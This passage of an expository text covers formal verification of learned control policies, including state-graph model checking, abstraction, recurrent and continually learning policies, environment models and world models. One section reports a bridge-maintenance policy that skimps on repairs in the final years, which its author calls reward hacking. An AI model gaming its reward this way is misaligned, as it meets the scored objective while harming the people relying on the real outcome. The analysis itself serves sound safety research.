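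The result is less discouraging than it sounds because it depends on letting a short problem description specify extremely long numbers. If the numbers have a fixed length, such as 8 bits, a violating input is a short certificate that can be checked by running the network. The problem is then in NP, as it is for ReLU networks with real numbers.

The most extreme form of quantisation uses a single bit. VNN-COMP has a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers whose units output only the sign of their sum. In 2026 α,β-CROWN found violations in 36 of the 45 instances, and no tool proved any property. At most nine of the properties can be true, so there was little to prove, but only three of the thirteen tools solved any instance.

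## Building the state graph of a learned policy

The verifiers in the previous section prove properties of a single run of a network. A learned policy runs repeatedly, and each action it chooses affects what it observes next. To find out whether a learned lift controller ever moves the car with its door open, a verifier has to follow the controller and the lift together, as the model checker did with the hand-written controller. If we assume for now that the model of the environment is right, the question is whether a tool can build the state graph with the time and memory available.

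### One decision and a whole trajectory

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes step-wise from multi-step verification. A step-wise check tests whether the policy can choose an unsafe action in a given state, or in a small region around it. In one example, a robot with an obstacle directly ahead must never choose "forward", even if its distance readings are slightly off. An ordinary network verifier can check this without a model of the environment. A multi-step check tests whether the policy and its environment together can ever reach an unsafe state, which requires a model of the environment and far more computation. Only three entries in the survey's overview of tools are multi-step, and such tools have no standard benchmarks.

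A policy can pass step-wise checks and still be unsafe over time. Take a robot that can be at A, at B, at its goal or in a pit:

- From A, the policy's action takes the robot to the goal with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 the robot slips to B.
- From B, the robot gets back to A with probability 0.5 and falls into the pit with probability 0.5.

A step-wise check at A finds nothing wrong, because no single step from A leads to the pit. The policy may also be locally robust in both places, so that small sensor errors never change its action. Neither fact reveals the probability p that a robot starting at A ends up in the pit. To get there it must slip to B, and from B it either falls or starts again from A:

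p = 0.1 × (0.5p + 0.5)

This gives 0.95p = 0.05, so p is 1/19, or about 0.053.

In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) measured how much a policy's safety in individual states can differ from its safety over whole trajectories. They trained a policy to cross a small grid with holes, retrained it on a grid with the holes in different places, and tested it on the original grid. The retrained policy still chose a safe action in 88% of the critical states (those where at least one action can lead into a hole), but only 10% of its trajectories were safe. These averages are consistent with the policy choosing wrongly in one of eight critical states, and with that state being on its route in nine of ten training runs.

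In a second game, where the agent had to avoid poisoned apples, the gap was reversed. The retrained policy was safe in 93% of critical states, but all its trajectories were safe, apparently because it never reached the states where it would have acted unsafely.

Step-wise checks prove that a policy is safe from any safe start if they cover every critical state and the policy passes all of them. If no action the policy chooses can lead to an unsafe state in the next step, no trajectory from a safe start can reach one. But someone has to list all the critical states and their unsafe actions.

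### Asking the policy one state at a time

Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, present a tool that connects reinforcement learning with the model checker Storm. The tool builds the induced Markov chain, the graph that remains when the policy makes all the choices:

1. Start from the initial state.
2. Run the policy on that state to get its action.
3. Look up which states can follow that action and with what probabilities, and add them to the graph.
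4. Do the same for every new state.
5. When there are no new states left, pass the chain and the property to Storm.

Suppose the robot's environment model also contains a detour from A, with dozens more states. When the tool runs the policy at A, the policy returns the short route, so the tool adds the goal and B but none of the detour's states. The finished chain has four states, and Storm only has to solve the equation above.

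For a chain with millions of states, a checker usually approaches the solution by repeated calculation. Counting only the robot's first visit to B gives 0.05, adding a second visit raises this to 0.0525, and adding a third raises it to 0.052625. Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020), in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, say that users can easily swap the solvers that do these calculations.

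COOL-MC treats the network as a black box. It runs the network on one exact state at a time, so it needs no activation patterns or output bounds and works with any architecture. Its main limit is the number of states, rather than the number of activation patterns.

The chain records the actions the network chose on the computer that ran the check. On another computer, rounding differences could change the choice where two actions are nearly tied, and the chain would then be wrong. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) handles policies that choose at random by always taking the most probable action, so its results hold only if the deployed policy does the same.

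### Where memory runs out

Gross applied this method to games with several learned policies, on a computer with 16 GB of memory. One game was a Pokémon battle between two agents with one creature each. The model of a full battle did not fit in memory when all choices were left open, and the tool had not finished after 24 hours when both policies were fixed.

Gross then cut the game down to its final phase, with 20 hit points and one healing potion left. Even this model ran out of memory at 31,502,736 states and about 517 million transitions. With the policies fixed, the chain had 6,720 states, and the analysis took under seven minutes and showed that the first agent uses its potion with probability 0.65.

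In another game, agents take turns choosing between two gambles, one riskier than the other. The largest full model that Storm could check had 23 agents and 100,663,296 states; it could not check 24 agents. The state count equals 12 × 2²³, which suggests that each extra agent roughly doubles the model. With the policies fixed, the tool could handle more than 100 agents. The chain for 100 agents had only 100 states, but it took almost five minutes because the time to query the policies grows with the number of agents.

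Fixing the policy doesn't always help this much, as the measurements by Gross and colleagues show:

| Environment | States in the full model | States with the policy fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 |
| Stock market | 14,760 | 130 |
| Atari Crazy Climber | 57,344 | 8,193 |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 |
| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 grid | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 |

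In the collision task, an agent has to avoid two obstacles on a slippery grid. With 100 squares, there are 100³, or one million, ways to place the three objects. Chance can apparently produce every arrangement whatever the policy does, so fixing the policy removes hardly any states. But it reduces the number of transitions, from 118.6 million to 29.3 million on the smaller grid. This reduction allowed Storm to check the chain on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, which was too little for the full model.

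The check failed on the 12 × 12 grid, which has 144³ states, even with the policy fixed. More memory would help, but adding a third obstacle to the 10 × 10 grid would multiply the number of states by about 100. Fixing the policy should shrink the state graph greatly if the policy keeps the system within a small set of states, but only slightly if random disturbances can push it into any state.

### Three bridges over twenty years

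*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), a later paper with the same short title, applies the tool to bridge maintenance. Each year for 20 years, a network with four layers of 512 units chooses no work, minor repairs, major repairs or replacement for each of three bridges. The budget is renewed every four years. A state consists mainly of the condition of each bridge on a scale from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent), the money left and the year.

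The full model has 156,579 states and 50.9 million transitions. Fixing the policy leaves 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions. Building and checking the resulting chain took 51 seconds. The number of transitions fell more than 200-fold because the full model allows up to 63 affordable combinations of work in each state, while the policy picks one. The number of states needed also depends on the question. The tool needed only 5,174 to find the probability that any bridge becomes poor, because it could stop at the first poor bridge on each path.

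The probability that at least one bridge fails within the 20 years is 3.55%. The probability is 11.9% that at least one becomes critical and 36.2% that at least one becomes poor. The best possible policy would achieve 0% on all three. Gross invented most of the deterioration rates, so these figures don't apply to real bridges.

Storm could also check the full model, so Gross knows the best possible values and did not strictly need to fix the policy in this case. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) likewise acknowledges that its model of intensive care is small enough to check directly. But only the induced chain describes the policy an operator plans to use.

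Building the state graph also allows experiments on the policy. Gross changed the network's input so that the year always appeared to be one of the last four, then rebuilt the chain. The probability of failure rose to 7.5%. Gross concludes that the policy has learned to save on maintenance towards the end, and calls this a form of reward hacking. The model stops after year 20, so the policy receives no penalty for a bridge that would collapse in year 21. The 7.5% is exact for the modified policy, but the conclusion about the original policy is an inference. A more direct test would compare the repairs that the original policy makes early and late for bridges in the same condition.

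The network also seems too sensitive to the condition of bridge 1. Gross measured how strongly its output reacts to small changes in each input. When bridge 2 was the one in bad condition, the output still reacted more to the condition of bridge 1. When bridge 3 was the one in bad condition, its condition ranked sixth of the seven inputs. However, rounding the condition of bridge 1 to three levels left the probability of failure almost unchanged at 3.54%, so the policy gains little from the finer detail.

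COOL-MC could analyse this policy because the states are discrete, the policy has no memory and its training had finished. Many learned policies don't meet these conditions.

### Continuous states

A real robot's position can take any value in a range, and no tool can visit every value. Tools usually divide the range into regions and treat each region as one state. The graph has a transition from one region to another if any point in the first can lead to a point in the second. This over-approximates the system, so it can produce spurious counterexamples.

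Suppose a robot hops along a track, 1.5 metres at a time. It starts somewhere between 0 and 0.2 metres, and a ditch lies between 2 and 3 metres. The first hop ends between 1.5 and 1.7 metres and the second between 3.0 and 3.2, so the robot always clears the ditch.

If an engineer divides the track into one-metre regions, the robot starts in the region from 0 to 1 metre. A hop from that region can end anywhere between 1.5 and 2.5 metres, so the checker reports that the robot may land in the ditch. This is a false alarm, because the robot would have to start beyond the half-metre mark to land there, and it never does. Half-metre regions remove the false alarm, because the robot then goes from 0–0.5 to 1.5–2 and then to 3–3.5 metres.

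Tools can automate this repair with a loop called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes for simplified networks. The tool tests whether a counterexample is real. If it isn't, the tool uses it to find where the model needs more detail, then checks again. The extra detail can add many more regions to check. For a drone with three coordinates and three speeds, halving every region along all six dimensions multiplies the number of regions by 2⁶, or 64.

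A learned policy may choose different actions at different points of the same region. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (2021) avoids this by training the policy on regions instead of points, so that it takes the same action throughout each region. The next states can still fall in several regions, so the graph needs a transition to each.

When chance is involved, merging states makes the probabilities uncertain. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) bounds the probability of each action in a region from below and above, and computes an upper bound on the probability of failure.

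Such a bound can be far too high. Suppose that whenever the robot slips at A, it lands at a place near B, where it falls into the pit with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns to A. Its true chance of ending in the pit is then 0.011. If a tool merges this place with B, it can only place the probability of falling between 0.1 and 0.5. A safe bound must use 0.5, which gives 0.053 again, nearly five times the true value.

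### Policies with memory

A robot that can't observe everything it needs may have to remember what it saw earlier. It can then act differently in the same place, so the state has to include its memory. Suppose the robot takes the short route from A at first, but takes a safe detour once it has slipped. A becomes two states, "A, never slipped" and "A, slipped before", and the probability of ending in the pit is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. One remembered fact like this at most doubles the size of the graph.

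A recurrent neural network stores its memory as a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and updates it with each new observation. These numbers can take infinitely many values, so in general the tool can't list every combination of environment state and hidden state.

In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) train a recurrent network, record its observations and actions, and use these records to construct a smaller finite-state controller that replaces the network. The controller is a table with a few memory nodes. For each node and observation, it gives the probabilities of the next action and the next node.

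They construct the table either by merging histories after which the network behaved similarly or by training a second network whose memory can take only a fixed number of values. Storm then checks the controller together with the environment. With 520,000 environment states and three memory nodes, the chain has at most 1.56 million states.

The table shows the probability of reaching the goal in their three largest problems with controllers from the second method. SAYNT is an existing planner that searches for controllers without a neural network.

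| Problem | Environment states | Recurrent network (simulated) | Extracted controller (verified) | SAYNT (verified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 130,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Evade | 314,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

The verified figures apply to the controller, so an operator who wants the guarantee has to install the controller instead of the network. Doing so loses little performance in these problems. On a smaller problem with 11,000 states, SAYNT found a better controller than either method.

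The loss was larger when Hudák and colleagues needed one controller for many variants of a problem. In one case with 7,056 variants, the gap between network and controller widened as the network improved. When they tested the same kind of second network without restricting its memory, it matched the original network, so the small number of memory nodes caused the gap.

Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the recurrent network itself. For a robot at a given place, they ask what share of the network's possible hidden states make it choose a bad action, such as one that leads to a collision. Only hidden states that some real history can produce should count. They prove that computing this share exactly is #P-hard, as counting violations already is for networks without memory.

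RNN-ProVe estimates the share of feasible hidden states that lead to a bad action. During training, it records which hidden states occur at which places, then uses these records to train a classifier that recognises feasible ones. It then draws random hidden states, discards those that the classifier rejects, and counts the bad actions among the rest. The table gives the results for robots on grids of three sizes, with a million random draws each. The comparison method calculates the share using bounds instead of samples.

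| Grid | Hidden units | Bad actions, all hidden states | Bad actions, feasible hidden states | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 23.87% | 1.42% ± 1.0 | 1.44%, in 223 seconds |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 21.24% | 13.37% ± 1.05 | 13.01%, in 1,051 seconds |
| 16 × 16 | 12 | 4.94% | 0.79% ± 2.61 | none after 45 minutes |

On the smallest grid, including impossible hidden states makes the policy look about 17 times worse than it is. The survey by Marzari and colleagues identifies this as a key problem for recurrent policies, because tools that enclose the hidden states in simple boxes can't separate the states that can occur from those that can't. The resulting false alarms resemble the hopping robot's imaginary start at 0.8 metres.

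Once the classifier is trained, RNN-ProVe takes less than a tenth of a second. However, its results are estimates with 99% confidence, and on the largest grid the margin of error is too wide to distinguish 0.79% from zero. The margin also depends on the classifier being as accurate on random hidden states as it was on its test data. The percentage weights every feasible hidden state equally, however rarely the robot would be in it, so it may differ from the share of bad actions in use. It also applies to single steps and doesn't give the probability that a whole trajectory ends in a collision. The networks are small, with at most 32 hidden units even in a further task where several robots push a box together.

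### Policies that keep learning

If a policy keeps learning after the check, any update can change its action in some states, which changes the transitions out of those states. An engineer can rebuild the chain, and COOL-MC can check a policy at any stage of training. But the chain for the 10 × 10 collision grid took 52 minutes to build, which is too slow to repeat after every update.

SafeAdapt, Anisimov and colleagues' method, restricts the updates instead. Before retraining, it calculates a range for each weight such that any network with all its weights in range is safe in every critical state of the old task. It uses interval propagation, with intervals for the weights rather than the inputs. After each update, it moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest limit. Every version of the policy is then safe on the old task without a new check.

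The calculation relies on the fact that the most probable action must be safe if the network gives the k safe actions in a state a total probability of more than k/(k + 1). At least one safe action then has a probability above 1/(k + 1), while all the unsafe actions together have less than that. With three safe actions, for example, the threshold is 75%.

SafeAdapt kept 100% of trajectories safe on the grid where unrestricted retraining had left 10% safe, and the policy still learned the new task perfectly. A common alternative, which discourages changes to important weights but doesn't forbid them, kept 60% safe. On an 8 × 8 grid, SafeAdapt's restrictions slightly reduced performance on the new task.

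The guarantee covers only the old task, so the agent may still fall into holes in the new grid. It also requires a finite list of critical states with at least one safe action in each, and a deployed policy that always takes its most probable action. A shield, which overrides unsafe actions while the system runs, would allow unrestricted learning but leave the policy itself unsafe. Anisimov and colleagues have not yet studied how the permitted ranges depend on the network's architecture. In a deep network, loose interval bounds could make the ranges too narrow for the policy to learn anything new.

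## When the model of the environment is wrong or missing

The robot in the previous section ends up in the pit with probability 0.053 only if it slips with probability 0.1, a figure someone put into the model. COOL-MC computes the consequences of such figures but cannot check them. For some programs, engineers can write an environment model they have good reason to trust, because the environment is software that people designed.

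### Operating systems and device drivers

KLEE, a symbolic execution tool for C programs, replaces parts of the operating system with models written in C. The models use about 2,500 lines of code to cover roughly 40 system calls, such as those for opening and reading files. The modelled file system has a single directory with a fixed number of symbolic files, whose contents can be anything. If a program opens a file with a symbolic name, KLEE follows one path for each file the name could match and one in which the call fails. An optional setting makes other calls fail too, as they might if the disk were full.

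On 89 standard Unix tools, these simulated failures raised the line coverage of KLEE's tests from 79.9% to 84.5%. For pwd, which prints the name of the current directory, coverage rose from 21.2% to 72.6%. Engineers can then rerun the tests on the ordinary program with real files. The rerun will often show if the model allowed something impossible, but it can't reveal behaviour that the model leaves out.

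Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier checks whether device drivers use the Windows kernel correctly, for example whether a driver ever acquires the same lock twice without releasing it first. The tool replaces the kernel with a model that *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006) describes as "quite hostile" to the driver. One part of the model calls the driver's routines in many ways. The other part consists of stubs, short stand-ins for the kernel functions that the driver calls. One stub picks an arbitrary number and returns "success" if it is 0 and "insufficient resources" otherwise. The checker follows both cases at every call, however rarely the real function fails.

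This over-approximation works well for drivers. Ball and colleagues reviewed a number of error reports with the drivers' developers, who accepted 75% to 80% as real errors. All the false reports came from inaccuracies in the rules or the environment model. After several more years of work on both, 90% of reports were real errors for drivers that use an older Windows interface, and 98% for those that use a newer one (*A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*, 2011). These percentages don't account for errors the tool missed because a stub left out something the kernel does.

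Static Driver Verifier needs a separate environment model for each kind of driver. Lahiri, Lal and colleagues report in *Angelic Checking within Static Driver Verifier* that the tool produces false alarms or runs into scaling problems when engineers apply it to new kinds of driver without writing one.

### Permissive models of traffic

A hostile kernel model is useful for verifying device drivers because the kernel can act on a driver in only a limited number of ways, and a good driver should handle all of them. A hostile model of other road users is less useful for verifying a car, because they can act in far more ways and no car can handle them all.

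Suppose two cars approach each other on a narrow road, each at 20 m/s, on lines two metres apart. A permissive model lets the other driver make any physically possible manoeuvre. With a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², the oncoming car crosses the two metres in one second, while the gap between the cars shrinks by 40 metres. If it swerves from less than 40 metres away, the controller has under a second to react and may be unable to avoid a crash. The checker will therefore report a possible crash nearly every time two cars meet, although drivers almost never swerve like this. Seshia and colleagues point out that in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to define all the variables a model would need.

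An engineer can narrow the model by describing what other people want instead of everything they might do. In *Pareto-Rational Verification* (2022), by Bruyère, Raskin and Tamines, the engineer lists the environment's objectives. The checker then considers only behaviour that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative would achieve the same objectives and at least one more. Suppose the other road users want every traffic light to turn green eventually and to cross without an accident. A run in which the lights work but two cars collide achieves only the first objective. If some other run achieves both, the checker ignores the run with the collision.

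This removes many false alarms, but the proof now depends on the list of objectives and on people pursuing them, so it doesn't cover a driver who is drunk or asleep.

### A valid proof and a car that doesn't stop

Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, examine proofs about software that controls physical machines. They find three assumptions that fail for real autonomous systems:

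- The system has a symbolic description of the world, such as the positions of all relevant obstacles, at least within some margin of error.
- The designer knows what the system and all other agents might do in each state.
- The designer has equations of motion that predict the effects of those actions accurately enough.

Their example is a car at position x that approaches a stop sign at position m with speed v. Its brakes slow it by b metres per second every second, so it needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. The controller chooses between braking and accelerating at a rate A, and it makes a new choice at least every ε seconds. It may always brake, but it may accelerate only if

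2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv)

The condition follows from the stopping distance. If the car accelerates for ε seconds, it covers vε + Aε²/2 metres and its speed rises to v + Aε. The condition holds exactly when the car could then still stop before the sign. A theorem prover can confirm that a car that starts with enough room to stop never passes the sign, however many choices the controller makes.

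Suppose an engineer sets b to 8 m/s². At 20 m/s, the car needs 400/16 = 25 metres to stop, so the controller can start braking 25 metres before the sign. On a wet road the brakes achieve only 5 m/s², and the car needs 400/10 = 40 metres. It passes the sign at about 12 m/s, or 44 km/h, and stops 15 metres beyond it.

The proof is still valid, and it holds for every positive value of b. With b = 5, the controller would have started to brake 40 metres before the sign. The mistake was setting b to 8, a value that came from outside the proof.

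Assuming a deceleration of 5 m/s² from the start would make the car safe on both roads. But on ice the brakes might achieve only 1 m/s², and the car would need 200 metres to stop. A controller that allowed for ice everywhere would have to start slowing down 200 metres before every stop sign, even in summer.

An error in a probability has a similar effect. If the robot slips at A with probability q, its risk of ending up in the pit is

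p = q × (0.5p + 0.5), which gives p = q/(2 − q)

If the robot slips with probability q = 0.1, the risk is 0.053, and if q = 0.2, it is 0.111. If the requirement is a risk of at most 0.1, a checker that assumes q = 0.1 approves the policy. Its calculation is correct, but if q is actually 0.2, the policy fails the requirement.

### Networks in a loop with known equations

An annual competition tests how well tools can track the combined behavior of a neural network and a physical system when the equations of motion are known. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results for four tools on 12 benchmarks. Each benchmark supplies a trained controller, a set of starting states, a requirement and the system's differential equations.

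The tools compute a reachable set, which contains every state the system can get into. In most benchmarks, the network reads the state at regular intervals, and its command stays fixed until the next reading. The calculation then goes roughly as follows:

1. Take the set of all possible starting states.
2. Compute bounds on the network's output for that set.
3. Enclose every motion that the equations allow under those commands until the next reading.
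4. Compare the enclosure with the requirement, then repeat from the states at the end of the interval.

Small overestimates accumulate from step to step, as they do from layer to layer in a deep network. Suppose a position x lies between 1 and 1.2, and every half second the controller sets the velocity to −x. Each step halves x, so the next position lies between 0.5 and 0.6. Interval arithmetic treats position and velocity as unrelated, so it adds a change between −0.6 and −0.5 to a position between 1 and 1.2 and gets a range from 0.4 to 0.7. Each step makes the computed range 1.5 times as wide, although the real range halves in width. After ten steps, the computed range is about 11.5 wide and the real one is about 0.0002 wide.

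To avoid this, three of the tools use polynomials or similar expressions that keep track of how the current state depends on the starting state. Tools can also split the starting set and analyse each part separately. A selection of the results shows how much the difficulty varies:

| System | Hidden layers × units | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 × 20 | 5 s | all four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
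| Navigation, trained for robustness | 2 × 64 | 6 s | all four tools proved it, in 2 to 33 seconds |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 2 × 64 | 6 s | two tools proved it, in 135 and 412 seconds |
| Quadrotor | 3 × 64 | 5 s | two tools proved it, in 33 seconds and 58 minutes |
| Aeroplane | not listed | 2 s | three tools found a violation |
| Pole balanced on a cart | not listed | 10 s | one tool proved an easier version |
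| Spacecraft docking | 2 × 256 | 40 s | no tool reached a verdict |

No controller has more than a thousand units, and most runs last ten seconds or less. The easier version of the pole problem shrinks the starting range to 40% of its original width in each of four dimensions, which leaves 2.6% of the volume. JuliaReach, one of the tools, failed on the full quadrotor problem but succeeded when the starting range was a hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions, which leaves a trillionth of the volume. The set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025.

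All these results assume the supplied equations are correct, but some of the equations are obviously simplified. The aeroplane has a mass of 1 and flies under a gravity of 1. In the cruise-control benchmark, the car in front starts at least 79 metres ahead and brakes in one prescribed way, so the proof doesn't cover a driver who brakes harder.

A collision-avoidance benchmark shows how much a verdict can depend on how the pilot is modelled. Once a second, a network advises the pilot to climb, descend or carry on, and the pilot can follow most advice with any of three accelerations. The requirement covers all three, but tools that can't handle every combination may fix one choice, either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closest to the other aircraft. For a starting descent of 22.5 feet per second, with the same network and aircraft, CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved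 the system safe with the middle choice and found a violation with the closest-approach choice.

The assumed timing of the controller can also change the result. Three tools proved that a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds brings a pendulum into the required range within half a second. The fourth, immrax, assumes that the controller reacts continuously, and under that assumption the pendulum reaches the range too late.

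### Generated images in place of a camera

The controllers in the competition receive numbers such as positions and speeds. When a controller receives images instead, engineers replace the camera with a learned image generator, as in the lift example. Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2022) trained such a generator in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*.

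Their controller steers an aircraft on the ground. The generator g takes the aircraft's state s and a few extra numbers z, which stand for everything else that affects the picture, and produces a plausible image. Connecting it to the controller C gives a single network,

C(g(s, z))

This network has only a few inputs, rather than one per pixel, so existing tools for closed loops can analyse it. The researchers proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre.

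The proof covers the images that the generator produces when z stays within the chosen range. Leaving out real cases is the more dangerous error in any environment model, so Katz and colleagues measure recall, the share of plausible images that the generator captures.

A generator with high recall for single images can still have much lower recall for whole journeys. If it covers 99% of the images a camera delivers and its misses are independent, the chance that it covers 100 images in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In practice, misses tend to cluster, because a dirty lens affects every image until someone cleans it. The generator may then cover most journeys completely and miss almost every image in a few.

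A real image will also almost never match a generated one in every pixel, so a measure of recall has to count a real image as covered if it is within some distance of a generated one. To extend the proof to real images, an engineer would need to show that the controller is locally robust within that distance of every generated image.

### Checking the assumptions while the system runs

If engineers can't confirm an assumption in advance, the system may be able to check it during operation. Seshia and colleagues propose looking for assumptions that are sufficient to guarantee the requirement and that the system can monitor efficiently. Ideally these would be the weakest sufficient assumptions, so that the guarantee applies as often as possible, but those may be too hard to monitor, and an engineer may have to use stronger ones. When they wrote, Seshia and colleagues had found such assumptions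 automatically only in simple cases.

Fulton and colleagues also recommend continuous checks. In the stop-sign example, a monitor can compare the car's expected and measured deceleration. After a tenth of a second of braking, the car should have slowed by 0.8 m/s, but on the wet road it has slowed by only 0.5 m/s. The monitor detects the error almost immediately, but the sign is then only 23 metres away and the car needs 38 metres to stop.

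A monitor is therefore useful only if it raises the alarm while a safe action is still available. The car could test its brakes gently well before the sign, or estimate the grip from the spin of its wheels. Both methods rely on further assumptions, for example that the road near the sign is as slippery as the road where the car took the measurement.

The system also has to respond to the alarm. Fulton and colleagues report that minimising the difference between prediction and reality works well if the errors are small and intermittent, but they don't consider it a principled solution. They would prefer a system that works out why its predictions failed, builds a corrected model and generates a new controller with a new proof.

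### Ranges instead of single probabilities

An engineer who estimates a probability from data can give the checker the whole range the data support. Seshia and colleagues point to convex Markov decision processes, in which each transition has a set of possible probabilities. The checker computes the risk for the worst values in those sets.

The table applies this to a case where an engineer has watched the robot at A and counted how often it slipped. The third column gives the 95% confidence interval for the slip probability, and the fourth gives the resulting risk of ending up in the pit.

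| Trials | Slips | Slip probability | Risk of the pit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4.9% to 17.6% | 0.025 to 0.097 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 8.2% to 12.0% | 0.043 to 0.064 |

Both sets of data support a claim that the risk is at most 0.1, but only the larger set supports a limit of 0.07. If the true slip probability is 0.2, neither range contains it. This could happen by bad luck, or because the trials took place on a dry floor and the robot works on a wet one.

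Ranges also can't make up for a missing transition. If the robot sometimes slips from A directly into the pit but the model has no such transition, the calculation leaves out that risk, whatever ranges it uses for the other transitions.

### From pixels to symbols

Fulton and colleagues' own system, FOSSIL, extracts object positions from images, so it doesn't need the state of the world to be supplied in symbols. They tried it on the Atari game Road Runner, in which a bird has to avoid a coyote and a car. FOSSIL finds these objects in each frame by comparing parts of the image with stored templates. It then uses their positions to determine which actions are safe, and the learning agent can choose only among those.

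The policy still learns from the whole image, including the seed the bird has to collect, which affects the score but not safety. The designers therefore had to model only the objects that could cause harm.

Template matching suits a game where the coyote looks much the same in every frame. Fulton and colleagues acknowledge that FOSSIL doesn't ensure that the matching is robust. If the matching misses the coyote, the safety check runs on the wrong positions and may approve a fatal move.

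A second version, FOSSIL+, starts with a list of its possible actions and learns what they do. Fulton and colleagues found that its restrictions were far better than those based on assumptions made in advance, though they call these experiments exploratory. In another test, penalising the agent for attempting unsafe actions lowered its performance and did not teach it to avoid unsafe states.

### Learned world models and their errors

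A program can also learn the entire environment model from data. This learned model, called a world model, predicts the next state and usually the reward for each action. The guarantee then depends on how accurate the predictions are.

Suppose that in every state, the model's probability for any set of next states is wrong by at most ε. Over n steps, the model's probability of an accident is then wrong by at most nε. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, the error could be as large as 0.1. To support a claim about a risk of one in a million over 100 steps, ε would have to be well below one in 100 million.

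Training doesn't provide such a limit, because it measures the average error on the data collected so far. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example in which the current policy almost never takes an action that leads to a certain region, so the world model can be completely wrong about that region with hardly any effect on the average error. The model predicts a reward of 20 there, although every action in the region has a negative reward. A new policy planned with this model goes straight to the region.

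The remedy limits how much the policy changes in each update. For every action in every state, the new probability divided by the old one must lie between 2 − C and C, where C is a constant between 1 and 2. With C = 1.2, an action with probability 0.5 can move to any value between 0.4 and 0.6, but an action with probability 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012. The agent therefore enters unfamiliar regions gradually and can collect data there before it depends on the model's predictions.

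For finite sets of states and actions, Delgrange and colleagues prove that a sequence of such ideal updates never makes the policy worse and converges to the best one. They also prove that if the prediction errors are small and the policy stays within the limits, a policy that improves in the world model also improves in the real environment, up to a controlled error. On 57 Atari games, their algorithm matched or exceeded strong existing methods.

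"Safe" in this work means that a new policy's expected reward is not substantially lower than the previous policy's. A policy can meet that standard and still reach dangerous states, especially if the previous policy did too.

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes that a system keep estimating its world model's local error as it moves around, for a verifier to use. A warehouse robot trained in the main corridor, for example, may find a shortcut that its world model predicts to be safe only because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use it. With an error estimate, the verifier could mark the shortcut as uncertified. Existing error estimates are conservative and often assume that the data come from a fixed source or that the agent has explored every state. The paper is a research agenda, and nobody has yet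 built the complete system.

### Correct proofs from incorrect rules

*Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when AI agents work out the rules of an environment and then prove theorems about it. The system plays an unfamiliar computer game, writes the game's rules as short programs and revises any rule that contradicts its observations. It then translates the rules into the language of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

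The researchers modified two levels of a game so that no player could win them within the allowed budget. One level required at least 19 units and had a budget of 18, and the other required at least 36 and had a budget of 35. In all six runs, the system produced a Lean-checked proof that its model of the level had no winning sequence within the budget. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, working with ordinary coding tools, produced no such proof in twelve runs.

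Each proof also gave a minimum cost for winning, and in two of the six runs this minimum was wrong for the real game. One proof put it at 20 instead of 19, because the system hadn't discovered that the player could collect fuel by growing onto it. The other put it at 47, because the system had misunderstood why a shot failed. Lean correctly accepted both proofs, since they followed from the rules it received.

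The researchers then told the system that a win existed below the minimum it had given, without describing that win. The system found and repaired the faulty rules within four more attempts, and all six minimums were then correct. An explicit list of rules helps with such repairs. In a separate test, the researchers put one false rule into a model and asked Claude to find a case in which the model and the game disagreed. Claude succeeded in 16 of 42 runs, and in 29 of 42 when it also had a list of the rules that the proof used.

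The hint came from people who could search the game exhaustively and knew the right answer. Outside a game, usually nobody knows whether a better route exists, and the first sign of a false rule may be an accident. The games are also deterministic and have discrete actions with immediate, visible results, so their rules are much easier to discover than those of a warehouse or a road.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

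*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using proofs to make advanced AI systems safe. The proposal resembles the schemes that two of its co-authors, Seshia and Wing, had described earlier. A world model serves as the environment model, and a specification of acceptable effects serves as the property. The verifier produces a certificate that others can check, and the guarantee is explicitly relative to the world model.

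Andrew Dickson objects to this programme in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to complete sets of symbolic rules. Even if they did, it would be very hard to collect data about the initial conditions that is accurate enough to derive strong guarantees. Engineers have known about such limits for decades, and Dickson finds it puzzling that leading advocates have mostly dismissed them.

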